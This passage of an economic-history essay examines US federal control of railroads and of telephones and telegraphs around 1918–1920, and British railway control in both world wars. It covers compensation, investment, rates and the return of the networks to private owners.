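| 1922 | Owners | $429 million | $444 million |
| 1923 | Owners | $1,059 million | $1,053 million |

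In current dollars, spending fell by more than a third between 1920 and 1922, but after adjustment it hardly changed because prices fell so sharply. The apparent jump in 1921 is less certain. Railroad construction uses a lot of labour, and wages fell much less than wholesale prices that year, so the index probably exaggerates how much work the companies got for their money. The doubling in 1923 is too large for the price index to explain.

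Spending before the war is harder to establish, but the companies' books allow a rough estimate. Their recorded investment in track, buildings and equipment rose from $13.0 billion in June 1907 to $19.8 billion at the end of 1920. Subtracting spending in 1918–1920 leaves a rise of about $500 million a year up to the end of 1917, or very roughly $670 million in 1926 prices. By that estimate, real investment under federal control was about a third below the average of the previous decade. The true gap was probably wider, since the pre-war figure is net of property the companies had scrapped and the wartime figure is not. But most railroads had cut their building programmes after 1910, so the government may have invested no less than the owners had just before the takeover.

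The timing of the spending is consistent with a temporary operator. Officials authorised and began most of the programme in 1918, and a large part of the spending in 1919 went on finishing it. In January and February 1920 they spent at an annual rate of only $222 million. Construction is slow in winter, so this rate exaggerates the decline, but the government had little reason to start projects just before its control ended.

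The split in equipment purchases also changed. In 1918 the railroads bought $161 million of new equipment and the Administration bought $118 million. In 1919, the year after the fighting ended, the railroads' purchases fell to $64 million and the Administration's rose to $239 million. The government was therefore choosing most of the new locomotives and cars that year, although the owners would use them for decades.

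Cunningham mainly criticizes these choices for serving the emergency. The Administration bought what it needed to move war traffic over a unified system, while each company would have considered its own future traffic and its competitors. A yard that relieved congestion near a port in 1918 might be of little use once the company's freight returned to its old route. The government advanced most of the money from its revolving fund, but the companies later took on the cost, with what Cunningham calls minor exceptions.

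Many of the wartime freight cars were useful immediately, because traffic in 1920 was heavier than in 1918 and the railroads were short of equipment. Their price was a more general problem, because wholesale prices fell by about 30 per cent between 1919 and 1922. If freight car prices fell by the same proportion, a company that took over cars bought for $1 million in 1919 could have bought the same cars for about $700,000 in 1922. At 6 per cent, it would be paying $18,000 a year in interest on the extra $300,000, even if every car was full.

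### The dispute over maintenance

The owners also said that the government had returned their property in worse condition than it had found it. According to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, Hines kept maintenance to a minimum because he did not think public money should be used to increase the railroads' value. That was a defensible reason to limit improvements, but the Federal Control Act required the government to return each line in substantially as good repair as when it took over.

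The government defended its maintenance largely by comparing it with what the companies had done in the years before control, after allowing for higher prices. The two sides could still disagree about how to measure labour. Suppose a railroad had paid for 100,000 hours of track work each year before the war, and the government paid for the same number. If wartime crews worked at four-fifths of the old pace, the line received the equivalent of only 80,000 hours. The owner could then say a fifth of the work was missing, even though the government had bought as many hours as before.

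Cunningham thought that employees' morale had fallen under federal control, partly because power had moved from local managers to Washington. George Soule, a director of the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published Cunningham's survey, objected in a footnote that low morale in 1920 was mainly due to the cost of living, which had risen much faster than wages in 1919. If Soule was right, morale might have fallen just as much under private operation.

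The condition of the equipment partly supports the owners. In 1920, 24.5 per cent of freight locomotives were out of service for repairs, compared with 16.1 per cent in 1927. But private companies deferred maintenance too. The locomotive share was still 25.5 per cent in 1922, more than two years after the owners had resumed control, when most of their repair workers were on strike. The share of freight cars out of service rose from 7.0 per cent in 1920 to 13.2 per cent in 1921. (Cunningham also gives a count of 252,000 cars for 1920, which would be about 10 per cent of the fleet, so one of his figures for that year must be wrong.) Traffic had slumped in 1921, and companies with idle cars had little reason to repair them.

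The companies' claims eventually totaled about $1 billion, and maintenance was the largest category. The government compensated owners for deferred maintenance, but it also had claims against many companies, including for money it had lent them for improvements. Davis settled with the companies one by one, paying some and collecting from others, and the government's net payment was a small fraction of what they had asked for. The settlements ended the dispute without establishing how much maintenance the government had skipped.

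### The return to the owners

At the end of 1918 McAdoo asked Congress to extend federal control for five years, so that the country could test unified operation in peacetime. Owners wanted a settled end date and better rates. The railway unions wanted to keep their wartime gains, and in 1919 they backed a plan by their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, for permanent public ownership.

Under the Plumb Plan, the government would have bought the railroads with public bonds and leased them to a new operating corporation. The President, the operating officers and the other employees would each have chosen five of its 15 directors. After expenses and interest on the bonds, the government and the employees would have divided any surplus. The plan would have changed who managed the railroads as well as nationalising them, because officers and other employees together would have chosen two-thirds of the board.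 Supporters expected a share in the surplus to make everyone more careful about costs. Opponents feared that this majority would raise wages and pass the cost to shippers, who would have only the President's five directors to protect them. Congress never came close to passing the plan.

President Wilson returned the railroads to their owners on 1 March 1920, two days after the Transportation Act became law. For the first six months the government guaranteed the companies' income at about the wartime rate. This avoided a sudden collapse while the ICC set new rates, but it also meant that the Treasury covered the shortfalls of lines the owners managed. The July wage award took effect during the guarantee, and the new rates began only on 28 August. The operating ratio for the year was about 94 per cent, the worst of the period. Because that figure combines two months of federal control, six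 months of private management under guarantee and four months in which the owners bore their own results, it is not a fair measure of any of the three.

The Act told the ICC to set rates that would give the railroads of each region, as a group, a fair return on the value of their property. Congress fixed that return at 5.5 per cent for the first two years and allowed the ICC to add up to half a percentage point for improvements. The ICC aimed for the full 6 per cent. It raised freight rates by 40 per cent in the East, 35 per cent in the West and 25 per cent in the South and the mountain and Pacific states. It raised passenger fares by about 20 per cent. The ICC valued the railroads at $18.9 billion, but the companies' books showed more than $20 billion, so the intended return was about 5.7 per cent of book value.

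Traffic then collapsed in the depression of 1921, and the companies earned 2.9 per cent. Farmers and other shippers demanded relief, and the ICC ordered a general reduction in freight rates in May 1922. It also lowered the fair return to 5.75 per cent. This return was only a target for setting rates, and the Treasury no longer made up the difference when the railroads fell short.

Because competing lines in a region had to charge the same rates, some would earn far more than others. Suppose a region has two railroads, each worth $100 million, and the ICC sets rates so that they earn $12 million between them. A busy, well-placed line might earn $9 million and the other $3 million. Under the recapture clause, the first railroad had to hand over half of its earnings above 6 per cent, or $1.5 million. The second earned 3 per cent, and as Cunningham points out, the law did not compensate it for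 the shortfall.

Congress hoped to solve this by consolidating strong and weak lines into a few systems of similar strength, which would earn similar returns at the same rates. The Act required the ICC to prepare a national plan and allowed it to approve only mergers that fitted the plan. The ICC published a tentative plan but found the final one so difficult that in 1927 its chairman told Congress it would prefer to be relieved of the task. Companies could still combine through leases or share purchases, but the Act had prevented any full consolidation by the time Cunningham wrote.

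The Act ended government operation, but it also required railroads to get the ICC's approval before issuing shares or most bonds, as they had needed the President's approval during the war.

### Management and efficiency in the 1920s

The owners spent their first three years dealing with labour disputes and a depression. In 1921 the Labor Board cut wages by 12 per cent, which took back roughly two-thirds of the increase it had awarded the year before. A second cut in 1922 led to a strike by the workers who repaired locomotives and cars. The strike failed, and on most railroads few of the strikers got their jobs back. Many companies then set up their own unions to replace the national ones, which undid part of the centralised bargaining of 1918–1920. The wartime work rules were harder to remove, and *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* blames them for decades of trouble when new technology made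 old jobs unnecessary.

In 1923 railroad executives committed to a joint improvement programme. They set a target of 30 miles a day for the average freight car, including time standing still, and tried to reduce the equipment out of service. Shippers formed regional boards that told the railroads in advance how many cars they would need. This coordination was voluntary, like the War Board's in 1917, but it worked well now that the railroads had more equipment and no sudden war traffic.

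| | 1920 | 1921 | 1923 | 1926 | 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per freight car per day | 25.1 | 22.4 | 27.8 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| Freight train speed, miles per hour | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Traffic units per hour of labour | 101 | 101 | 107 | 118 | 117 |
| Operating ratio, per cent | about 94 | 82.7 | 77.8 | 73.1 | 74.6 |
| Return on investment, per cent | not comparable | 2.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.5 |

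In this table, a ton-mile counts as one traffic unit and a passenger-mile as three. Almost everything in the table came from Cunningham's survey. He attributes most of the gain in output per hour to better equipment and the rest to improved morale and cooperation. In 1926 the railroads carried 8 per cent more freight than in 1920 without car shortages or congestion, using about the same number of freight cars and fewer locomotives. Deliveries were reliable enough for retail lumber dealers to reduce their stocks, which released about $600 million of capital by one official estimate.

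Comparison with 1920 makes the owners' performance look better than it was, because 1920 was such a disrupted year. But output per hour still rose by 10 per cent in the three years from 1923. That rise cannot simply be a recovery from federal control, since the owners had already been running the lines for three years by 1923.

The railroads had to pay for most of these improvements themselves. Between 1920 and 1927 their recorded investment rose by $4.6 billion and their outstanding shares and bonds by only $1.1 billion, so about three-quarters of the increase came from earnings and reserves. Only eight companies sold a substantial amount of new stock to the public for cash. In 1920 the Pennsylvania, one of the largest railroads, had to offer 7 per cent to sell a ten-year bond.

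Cunningham gave two reasons why companies invested so heavily while their property as a whole was earning less than 5 per cent. At first, they hoped the ICC would deliver the return Congress had promised. More importantly, new equipment could be profitable even on an unprofitable railroad. A locomotive that cost $50,000 and saved $5,000 a year in fuel and wages earned 10 per cent, whatever the older track and stations earned. Without it, the railroad's overall return would have been lower.

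### Explanations for the railroads' later weakness

Many owners blamed federal control for the railroads' low earnings. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in 1926 that government operation had "demoralized" the service, but added that the service had suffered from car shortages for many years before the war. Hines defended the Administration in *War History of American Railroads* (1928). His account is valuable because he ran the system for more than a year, but he also had his own record to protect.

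By a rough calculation, wartime investment could explain less than a quarter of the railroads' earnings shortfall from 1921 to 1927. Cunningham estimates that in those years they earned an average of $325 million a year less than a 5.75 per cent return would have given them. If the companies had owed the whole $1.2 billion of wartime spending at 6 per cent, the interest would have been $72 million a year. This calculation assumes the worst case, in which every new yard and freight car was worthless.

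Labour costs were probably a more important legacy. Average hourly pay was 67.6 cents in 1920 and still 64.4 cents in 1927, although wholesale prices had fallen by more than a third. But the 1920 figure includes the Labor Board's award, and the companies themselves agreed to increases after 1926. Output per worker continued to rise, though it may have grown more slowly because of the wartime rules.

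In *Enterprise Denied* (1971), Albro Martin argued that the problem began before the war, when the ICC starved the railroads of capital by refusing the rates they needed. Cunningham's figures support part of this argument. Net operating income fell from $805 million in the year to June 1910 to $679 million in the year to June 1915, and the companies cut back their building programmes. But Cunningham also mentions rising costs and slower growth in traffic. In 1916, war orders filled the railroads' spare capacity and they had their best year on record, with no large increase in rates. Low rates had left the railroads short of money for expansion, but weak traffic had also contributed.

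Postwar rate policy offers a better explanation than the takeover for the railroads' low returns in the later 1920s. Average freight revenue fell from 1.275 cents per ton-mile in 1921 to 1.080 cents in 1927. At the 1921 average, the railroads would have received about $836 million more in 1927 for the same freight. Slightly more than a third of that would have raised their return from 4.5 to 5.75 per cent. The estimate overstates what higher rates could have brought in, because some freight would not have been shipped or would have moved by road. Competition from cars and buses was already hurting the passenger business, which shrank by 28 per cent between 1920 and 1927.

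The railroads' position was also less desperate than the average return suggests. In 1927 about 70 per cent of their stock paid a dividend, the highest share on record, at an average of 8.5 per cent, while the weaker companies paid nothing. The 1920 Act had left this gap in place because it set common rates for whole regions but failed to combine the strong lines with the weak.

K. Austin Kerr's history of railroad politics from 1914 to 1920 treats the Transportation Act of 1920 as the outcome of a struggle among shippers, managers, investors and unions. That struggle helps explain why Congress promised railroads a fair return but left rates to a commission that shippers could pressure. None of the groups got all it wanted, and the promise proved weakest when traffic and farm prices fell together.

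In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs used the episode to support his argument that governments expand their powers during a crisis and give up only some of them afterwards, partly because people become used to the larger role. He called this a ratchet. Government operation of the railroads ended completely, but the ICC gained authority over minimum rates, securities, mergers, and the building and abandonment of lines. Congress also created a federal board to rule on wages.

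Higgs's argument depends on the war having caused these changes, which is hard to show. A congressional committee began investigating railroad regulation in 1916, before the United States entered the war, and the companies' financial trouble had already created pressure for a new law. The war may have made the law stronger or only brought it forward. Some of the new powers also didn't last. Congress abolished the Labor Board in 1926 and repealed the recapture clause in 1933. The ICC's control over mergers and new securities survived for decades, which fits his argument better.

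## US telephones and telegraphs under the Post Office, 1918–1919

The federal government took over the telephone and telegraph companies seven months after it took over the railroads and kept them for a year, until midnight on 31 July 1919. President Wilson put the Postmaster General, Albert S. Burleson, in charge. The network had about 22 million miles of telephone wire and 2.8 million miles of telegraph wire, according to a press cable in the Hawera & Normanby Star's *America* (1918). The largest owner was the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which ran long-distance lines and controlled the local companies of the Bell System. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (1918), Burleson valued Bell's property at about $1.2 billion and that of all other telephone companies at no more than $400 million. He valued Western Union, the largest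 telegraph company, at up to $155 million and its rival Postal Telegraph at up to $28 million.

### A precaution against a strike

Burleson had wanted public ownership since 1913. In his first annual report, that December, he called the telegraph a natural subject for government monopoly and said that every argument for owning it applied equally to the telephone. The next month he sent the Senate a report of almost 150 pages on the subject. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), a legal history of the takeover, notes that the United States was by then the only major country without a publicly owned telephone system.

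Wilson was less keen. He had written that regulation usually worked better than public ownership, and in December 1913 his administration settled an antitrust dispute with AT&T instead. In the settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T agreed to stop buying competing companies, sell its stake in Western Union, and connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines.

In January 1918 Representative James Aswell introduced a bill for permanent government operation of the telephones, but it died in committee. On 27 June he introduced a resolution that limited government control to the duration of the war. The House committee heard only Postmaster General Burleson and the Secretaries of War and the Navy, who all favoured public ownership. They warned that spies might learn military secrets and that a strike could cripple communications. The Senate committee heard only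 Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, who saw no need to take over the telegraphs and even less to take over the telephones. AT&T's vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, later said that both committees had refused to admit him.

There was little evidence of a military need for the takeover. Private companies had run the telephone and telegraph systems for more than a year of war, and in a three-day test in May 1916 the Navy had successfully used AT&T's network to link all its bases and ships. *government takeover of all telephone systems* (Galbi, 2010) concludes that no specific wartime need clearly justified the takeover.

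A telegraph strike was a real danger, because Western Union refused to accept a union. Its operators had called a strike for 8 July and postponed it only when the Secretary of Labor asked them to. But the threat of a strike was a reason to seize Western Union, not every telephone company in the country. Western Union's president, Newcomb Carlton, had said publicly that he would rather have a government takeover than a union, so a seizure might have suited the company whose policy had provoked the dispute.

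Supporters in Congress therefore presented the resolution as a precaution. Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph workers went on strike. The House approved the resolution by 222 votes to 4 after its sponsors produced a letter of support from him. He signed it on 16 July and took over every telephone and telegraph system six days later, although no strike had begun. The resolution, which he quoted in *A Proclamation* (1918), let him act whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence. His control would end when he proclaimed that ratifications of a peace treaty had been exchanged.

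### The contract with AT&T

Congress had set a compensation formula for the railroads but left the telephone and telegraph companies to negotiate theirs with Burleson. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, travelled to Washington expecting the worst and told two colleagues he had never felt so helpless. He then told Burleson to set the payment himself. Burleson, who had expected an autocrat interested only in profit, came to treat Vail as a friend and confidential adviser.

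The contract that Burleson approved on 5 October 1918 was generous. The government agreed to:

- maintain AT&T's dividend of $8 a share;
- preserve the 4.5 per cent fee that the local Bell companies paid the parent company under their licence contracts;
- pay taxes and other charges;
- allow 5.72 per cent a year for depreciation;
- keep the property in its existing state of repair and run it as efficiently as before;
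- protect AT&T against claims for injuries and expenses.

AT&T could also inspect the books. Janson and Yoo write that the government guaranteed the company's previous rate of return and assumed all the risks of operation.

The depreciation allowance of 5.72 per cent on property worth $1.2 billion came to almost $69 million a year, enough to replace everything in about seventeen and a half years. If the equipment lasted longer than that, the government was setting aside more than the plant lost in value. A rate one percentage point lower would have reduced the annual charge by $12 million. The allowance also gave AT&T some protection against deferred maintenance, because the government could not lower its reported costs simply by putting off replacements.

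AT&T's remaining risk was that the government would return the system with higher wages but the old rates, leaving the company to make a loss as soon as the guarantee ended. Vail also worried about new construction, and told Carlton he feared government control would make it impossible to raise capital. Carlton called the takeover "your salvation" and replied that the government would raise AT&T's rates and find it new money.

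The Post Office's printed contract proposal left the telephone company's name blank, so independent companies could presumably seek terms similar to AT&T's. But the independents had less influence over how the government carried out the terms, because they had fewer people in the new administration.

### Company managers in government service

The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. Burleson set up a Wire Control Board of himself, two Post Office officials and David J. Lewis, a former congressman who had campaigned for public ownership. On 1 August 1918 he ordered all company officers and employees to continue in their jobs. In December he transferred operations to a board of four executives, two from AT&T, one from Western Union and one from the independents. AT&T's general counsel, acting chief engineer and comptroller soon headed the board's legal, engineering and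 accounting departments. The Post Office "in effect hired AT&T to run its old business", according to American Heritage's *The Business of America* (2025).

McAdoo had made his railroad managers give up their company positions, but Burleson let AT&T's officers keep theirs while working for the government. They could therefore recommend higher rates as government officials and benefit from them as company officers after government control ended. Kingsbury told Congress in 1919 that Burleson had not interfered in AT&T's operations.

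Burleson interfered with companies that resisted his plans to merge the country's wires into one system. In November 1918 he ordered all telegraph companies to operate as one and to accept each other's messages. He also took over the undersea cables a week after the armistice, and critics said he was using the war as an excuse. Early in December he ordered Western Union to put its European cables under the management of its main rival, the Commercial Cable Company. Clarence Mackay, who headed Commercial Cable and was closely associated with Postal Telegraph, refused to combine the two systems, so Burleson gave control of the cables to Western Union's president instead. When Mackay's side continued to resist, Burleson replaced its officers and directors in March 1919 with A. F. Adams, the independents' member of the operating board.

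Western Union's labour dispute had been the best argument for the takeover, yet the company kept its managers and temporarily gained control of a competitor's cables. Mackay lost his position for opposing consolidation.

Burleson's labour policy satisfied almost nobody. Before the takeover, he told Congress that government telephone and telegraph workers should not belong to any outside organisation. In October 1918 he said the Post Office would treat union and non-union employees alike, but he said so mainly to correct a rumour that the government wanted employees to join unions. The five-member committee he appointed to examine pay consisted of two company representatives, two government officials and one trade unionist, Julia O'Connor of the telephone operators.

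In April 1919 the operators went on strike across much of New England. Burleson declared that strikes by government employees were "not permissible" and urged Wilson not to give in. He estimated that extending the Boston operators' demands to the whole country would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million and the independents nearly $12 million, slightly more in total than the $50 million or so that all his rate increases were supposed to raise. He had an interest in making the demands look expensive, but the comparison shows the difficulty of being responsible for both wages and rates. Under private ownership, the companies had refused wage increases and state commissions had resisted rate increases.

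### Charges, losses and new construction

Burleson began charging new subscribers for installation four weeks after he took over. AT&T had wanted such a charge for years.

| Date of order | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 August 1918 | Installation charge of $5, $10 or $15, depending on the monthly rate |
| 14 September 1918 | $3 charge for moving a telephone within the same premises, or for a change of name without a break in service |
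| 18 November 1918 | Installation charge cut to $3.50 |
| 13 December 1918 | Long-distance rates up 20 per cent from 21 January 1919, with large discounts at night |
| 19 March 1919 | Local rates up, as the operating board had recommended |

A household taking service at $2 a month first had to pay a $5 installation charge. Burleson said the charge was meant to save scarce labour and materials, and he acknowledged in his final report that it was unrelated to the cost of installation. That reason disappeared after the armistice, so he reduced the charge to the average cost of installation and kept it as a permanent commercial charge.

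The night discounts were a more imaginative way to save capital. Burleson halved long-distance rates from 8.30 p.m. to midnight and cut them by three-quarters from midnight to 4.30 a.m. A telephone network needs enough lines for its busiest hour, and most of them stand idle at other times. If a route carries 100 simultaneous calls in the morning and lower evening rates move 20 of them to the evening, the company needs 80 lines instead of 100.

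The increase in long-distance rates brought AT&T about $10 million. In April 1919 Burleson defended a 20 per cent rise in telegraph rates by saying that other prices had doubled. If he was right, the real price of a telegram had fallen by 40 per cent. But supporters of public ownership had promised lower charges, and customers noticed that they were paying more.

Even so, the government fell about $13 million short on its guarantee to AT&T. The company waived $4 million to get a quick settlement, and the Treasury paid the other $9 million. The Treasury also paid about $4 million to the independents and the telegraph companies, which brought its total payments to just over $13 million, less than 1 per cent of Burleson's valuation of all the property. A depreciation allowance set one percentage point lower would have removed most of the loss on AT&T's account.

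Kingsbury attributed the loss to the fact that the government "could not get the rates up as soon as the expenses went up". AT&T's payroll had risen from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper had doubled between 1914 and 1917. Higher local rates came only in the last few months of government control, and courts in ten states blocked $16 million of the increases. If the full $50 million in increases was an annual figure, as seems likely, about three months of it would have covered AT&T's shortfall.

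Construction suffered more than the companies' income. In August 1918 Burleson ordered the companies to limit extensions, and he later wrote that wartime shortages had made it necessary to "temporarily arrest the normal development of their business". Construction picked up quickly after the armistice. AT&T installed 168,000 new telephones in the first quarter of 1919, at an average capital cost of $150 each, or about $25 million in total. It had to pay close to 7 per cent for new capital, about two percentage points more than before the war. Annual interest on each new telephone was therefore about $10.50 instead of $7.50.

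Customers also complained about poor service, which both the companies and the Post Office blamed on staff shortages. F. B. MacKinnon of the independents' association said his members could not keep their operators. John Koons, Burleson's deputy, said hundreds of the companies' best men were in the Army. By its own count, Bell alone had more than 12,000 employees in military service (John and Laborie 2019, *'Circuits of Victory'*). These losses would have hurt the service under private management too, and Burleson had attacked the quality of Washington's telephone service in March 1918, months before he took it over. But Kingsbury said government control had caused a small loss of morale.

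### Why the wires went back after one year

Burleson reassured Vail at the start that he did not intend to keep the telephones. But on 29 November 1918 he drafted a statement in Wilson's name that asked Congress to continue government control and provide for buying the companies. Burleson argued that the purchase would pay for itself in about 25 years, because the government could borrow at lower interest rates than the companies and use the savings to repay the debt.

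His plan needed a fairly large difference between the government's borrowing rate and the rate the companies were already paying investors. If the government borrowed at 4.5 per cent, for example, the existing interest and dividends would have to average about 6.7 per cent of the purchase price to clear the debt in that time. On property worth nearly $1.8 billion, the difference would save about $40 million a year. A yearly loss of $13 million, like the one the Treasury covered for 1918–1919, would use up about a third of that saving.

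In December, the chairman of the House postal committee introduced a resolution that would have let Burleson negotiate purchases. But by 29 January 1919, a majority of the committee wanted to return the wires at the end of the year. Public ownership already lacked support before the New England strike and the increase in local rates, though both help explain why Congress acted five months sooner than the committee had proposed.

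By the summer Burleson had hardly any allies. State regulators were angry that he had overridden them on rates. Joseph Hayes, who represented the telegraph workers, complained that Sunday pay had fallen from time and a half to the ordinary rate. He told Congress that his members, unlike the railroad workers, wanted private control back. Vail and the head of the independents' association had asked for their property in May. Even Aswell said he owed the public an apology if government control meant higher rates. Wilson signed the law returning the wires on 11 July.

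Janson and Yoo give weight to all these political causes and to the promise that control would be temporary. That promise had more political than legal force, because the resolution let control last until a peace treaty was ratified. The Senate never approved the treaty, so without the new law Burleson could have kept control well beyond 1919.

Janson and Yoo also argue that government operation of a communications network works best where the technology is fairly stable, the risks are well defined and the service does not need large new investments. A private telephone company can sell shares to investors who accept the risk of a new technology, whereas a government has to rely on taxes, operating revenue or debt. They add that public agencies tend to avoid risk, and they cite European governments that protected their telegraphs from telephone competition even when they owned both.

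The telephone business needed unusual amounts of capital. AT&T's new telephones in the first quarter of 1919 cost about 2 per cent of the value of Bell's property, while the railroads' capital spending for all of 1919 was about 3 per cent of the value of theirs. Some of those telephones probably filled orders held back during the war, so the quarter may overstate normal growth. But Kingsbury said that a telephone company had to keep building "all the time every day", and he gave this need for money as one reason for higher rates. Heavy investment thus contributed to the rate increases that made Burleson unpopular.

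Technical change is a much weaker explanation for the return of the telephones and telegraphs to their owners in 1919. AT&T's own engineers continued to run the network, and a year was too short for cautious officials to hold back its technology. The railroads also went back to their owners, although their technology was changing more slowly. Radio, which the Navy had run since April 1917, was changing faster. Several companies held patents that blocked one another from making better equipment, and the Navy removed that obstacle by taking on the liability for infringement, which freed manufacturers to use all the patents. Congress still refused to let the Navy keep the stations.

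Some other governments kept their telephone systems for decades. Britain's network stayed in public ownership until 1984, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. In France, John and Laborie describe a state network that informed contemporaries considered outmoded, and a 1920 modernisation plan that collapsed in a dispute between the legislature and the telephone ministry. French deputies debated privatisation in 1921, but the state kept the telephones. The French case supports Janson and Yoo's worry about investment under public ownership, but it also shows that a government may keep a network despite poor investment.

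Politics more easily explains the American decision to return the wires. The war had ended, the companies wanted their property back, and customers, unions and state regulators had all found government control worse than what they had before. Burleson's personality and open ambition to keep the wires added to the opposition, but a more popular Postmaster General would still have had to choose between higher rates and larger losses.

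John and Laborie add that Bell's publicity, especially its accounts of the telephone network its employees built for the US Army in France, helped discredit public ownership. The main book about the network appeared in 1921, so it cannot have influenced the return of the wires to private control, but it may help explain why later proposals for public ownership failed.

### Rates, regulators and mergers afterwards

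The law returning the companies to private control kept Burleson's rates in force for up to four months, which gave the companies time to seek approval from state commissions. AT&T ended the year of government control with higher rates and a permanent installation charge. State commissions also adopted Burleson's practice of setting uniform rates over large areas, and statewide average rates were standard by the 1920s.

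Janson and Yoo see this as an early form of universal service, in which city customers subsidised rural ones. For local calls, rural customers may instead have subsidised city ones. The chairman of Wisconsin's regulatory commission testified in 1919 that service cost more in cities and that a uniform rate could hurt rural customers. Kingsbury agreed that city service cost more. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines at a manual switchboard, so a growing city needed more exchanges and expensive lines between them. Janson and Yoo themselves use this evidence to argue that the cost per telephone rose as a network grew.

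The states lost their legal challenge over rates during federal control. South Dakota sued in January 1919 to stop new charges for local service, and its supreme court granted an injunction in March. AT&T's general counsel worked with the Post Office's solicitor to bring the case quickly to the U.S. Supreme Court. On 2 June, in *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* (1919), the Court ruled 8–1 for the companies. It held that the takeover was within Congress's war power and that, while the United States operated the lines, a state that set local rates would be regulating what the federal government charged for its own service.

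The states relied on a clause in the joint resolution that preserved their "lawful police regulations". According to the Minnesota Supreme Court (1919) in a related case, they also argued that Congress had meant to give the government only limited control, such as priority for its own calls. The South Dakota ruling rejected the states' position. Kansas had brought its own suit in the U.S. Supreme Court over telephone rates, and officials in Illinois had similarly challenged Burleson's telegraph rates.

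This federal power did not last. In 1930 the Supreme Court required telephone companies to divide their property between interstate and local service, with states setting the local rates, and the Communications Act of 1934 barred the new federal regulator from controlling service within a state. The Court had allowed federal regulators much more influence over local railroad rates. Janson and Yoo think resentment of Burleson probably contributed to the difference. That is plausible, but the government had returned the wires eleven years before the 1930 decision, and almost all telephone calls were local anyway.

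Burleson also ordered competing telephone companies to go ahead with plans to merge, and he approved 34 mergers during the year. Many towns had two systems that did not connect, so a business might have to pay for both to reach all its customers. The independents still had about 45 per cent of the national market in 1913, but by 1934 Bell's share was 80 per cent. Janson and Yoo consider Burleson one of the main causes of AT&T's return to dominance.

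Their own evidence suggests a smaller role. Bell's purchases of telephone lines began to rise in 1917, before the takeover, because independents wanted to sell and the Justice Department had agreed to let Bell exchange lines with them. Purchases peaked in 1918 and fell in 1919 and 1920. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act, which the independents supported, ended antitrust review of telephone mergers. Bell bought at most 175,000 lines in any year between 1912 and 1921, and it installed nearly that many new telephones in the first three months of 1919. Some only replaced telephones that other customers had given up, but ordinary growth was probably at least as important to Bell's recovery as the mergers Burleson approved.

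## British railways under control in two world wars

The British government controlled the railways from August 1914 to August 1921, and again from September 1939 to the end of 1947. It returned them to their owners after the first period and nationalised them after the second. Company managers ran the trains in both wars, much as AT&T's managers had run the American telephones, but the government paid the owners differently. In the First World War it guaranteed their pre-war income and sent most of its traffic free. From 1941 it paid for its traffic, gave the owners a fixed annual sum and kept the surplus, which came to about £195 million by the end of 1945.

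### The takeover of 1914

Section 16 of the Regulation of the Forces Act 1871 allowed a minister to take possession of any railway in an emergency, and obliged its directors and staff to obey him. The power lasted only a week at a time, so the government had to keep renewing it. A milder law of 1888 gave priority to naval and military traffic. Tarran's doctoral thesis, *Britain's Railways and the State, 1908-21* (2004), explains that railway managers persuaded ministers before the war to use the older Act, because it would let them work all the lines as one system. Some officials had feared that taking possession would expose the state to enormous claims for compensation.

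On 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared war, the government took control of 130 railway companies with about 98 per cent of the network. It put them under the Railway Executive Committee, made up of the general managers of the leading companies. The President of the Board of Trade, the minister responsible for railways, was the committee's official chairman, but Herbert Walker of the London and South Western Railway did the chairman's work. A minister later admitted in Parliament that the Board of Trade had no staff for the purpose (Hansard, 1920). Each company kept its own management and followed the committee's instructions.

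### A guarantee in 1913 money

The 1871 Act entitled the companies to compensation, and they agreed with the government within days on how to calculate it. If the railways' combined net receipts (revenue minus working expenses) fell below their 1913 level, the government would make up the difference. The US Congress later used a three-year average instead of a single year. The British government at first insisted on paying less if receipts had already been falling in the first half of 1914. It dropped this condition in 1915, when the companies agreed to bear a quarter of the cost of a war bonus for many of their employees. It later added 4 per cent interest on capital works that had come into use too recently for their earnings to show in the 1913 accounts.

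Suppose a company took in £10 million in 1913 and spent £6 million, leaving £4 million. Wages and the price of materials then double, while the government freezes the company's charges and moves its troops by rail without paying. The company still takes in £10 million from the public but now spends £12 million, so the government must pay it £6 million to restore the £4 million. The owners bear none of the increase in running costs, but if other prices have doubled too, their £4 million buys only what £2 million bought before the war.

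Railway costs had doubled by 1918, while goods rates stayed at their 1914 level. Most passenger fares rose by half in 1917, but only because the government wanted fewer people to travel. According to Tarran, the state had paid the companies £95 million by the end of 1918, £17 million less than its traffic would have cost at civilian rates. *The Railway Gazette*, a trade journal, estimated that the state had saved more than £100 million, assuming that rates would otherwise have risen in line with costs. That estimate is probably too high, since even before the war the companies had found it hard to get regulators and traders to accept higher rates.

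Railway shareholders compared themselves with the owners of businesses that the government had left alone for longer. Between July 1914 and the end of 1917, the price of the London and North Western Railway's ordinary stock fell by about a quarter, while shares in the Cunard shipping line almost tripled. Government control does not explain the whole fall, because interest rates also rose. The government was borrowing at more than 5 per cent by 1917, and if investors want 5 per cent instead of 4, a stock with a fixed dividend loses a fifth of its value. Cunard's owners avoided this loss because the company's profits could grow.

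### Traffic, service and repairs to 1921

There are no reliable statistics on how much railway traffic grew during the First World War, according to *Inland Transport* (Savage, 1957), the official history of British transport in the Second World War. The government's freeze on railway charges certainly added to the growth, overloading the railways. Coastal shipping companies had to raise their rates as costs increased, so their customers moved freight to the railways, and by 1918 the coasting trade had shrunk to a third of its pre-war volume. Independent canals lost traffic in the same way.

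Passengers lost cheap excursions and the fastest trains at first, but most services survived until the end of 1916. Then the armies in France asked for railway equipment, and the committee sent 300 locomotives across the Channel and cancelled whole services at home. In 1915 three companies had begun sharing some of their open wagons instead of sending them home empty, and by 1917 the pool covered about three-quarters of the wagons that railways owned. The many wagons owned by private traders and collieries never joined. The committee also learned to refuse freight until its destination could unload it, as McAdoo's officials did in the United States. Walker thought this was perhaps one of the committee's best achievements.

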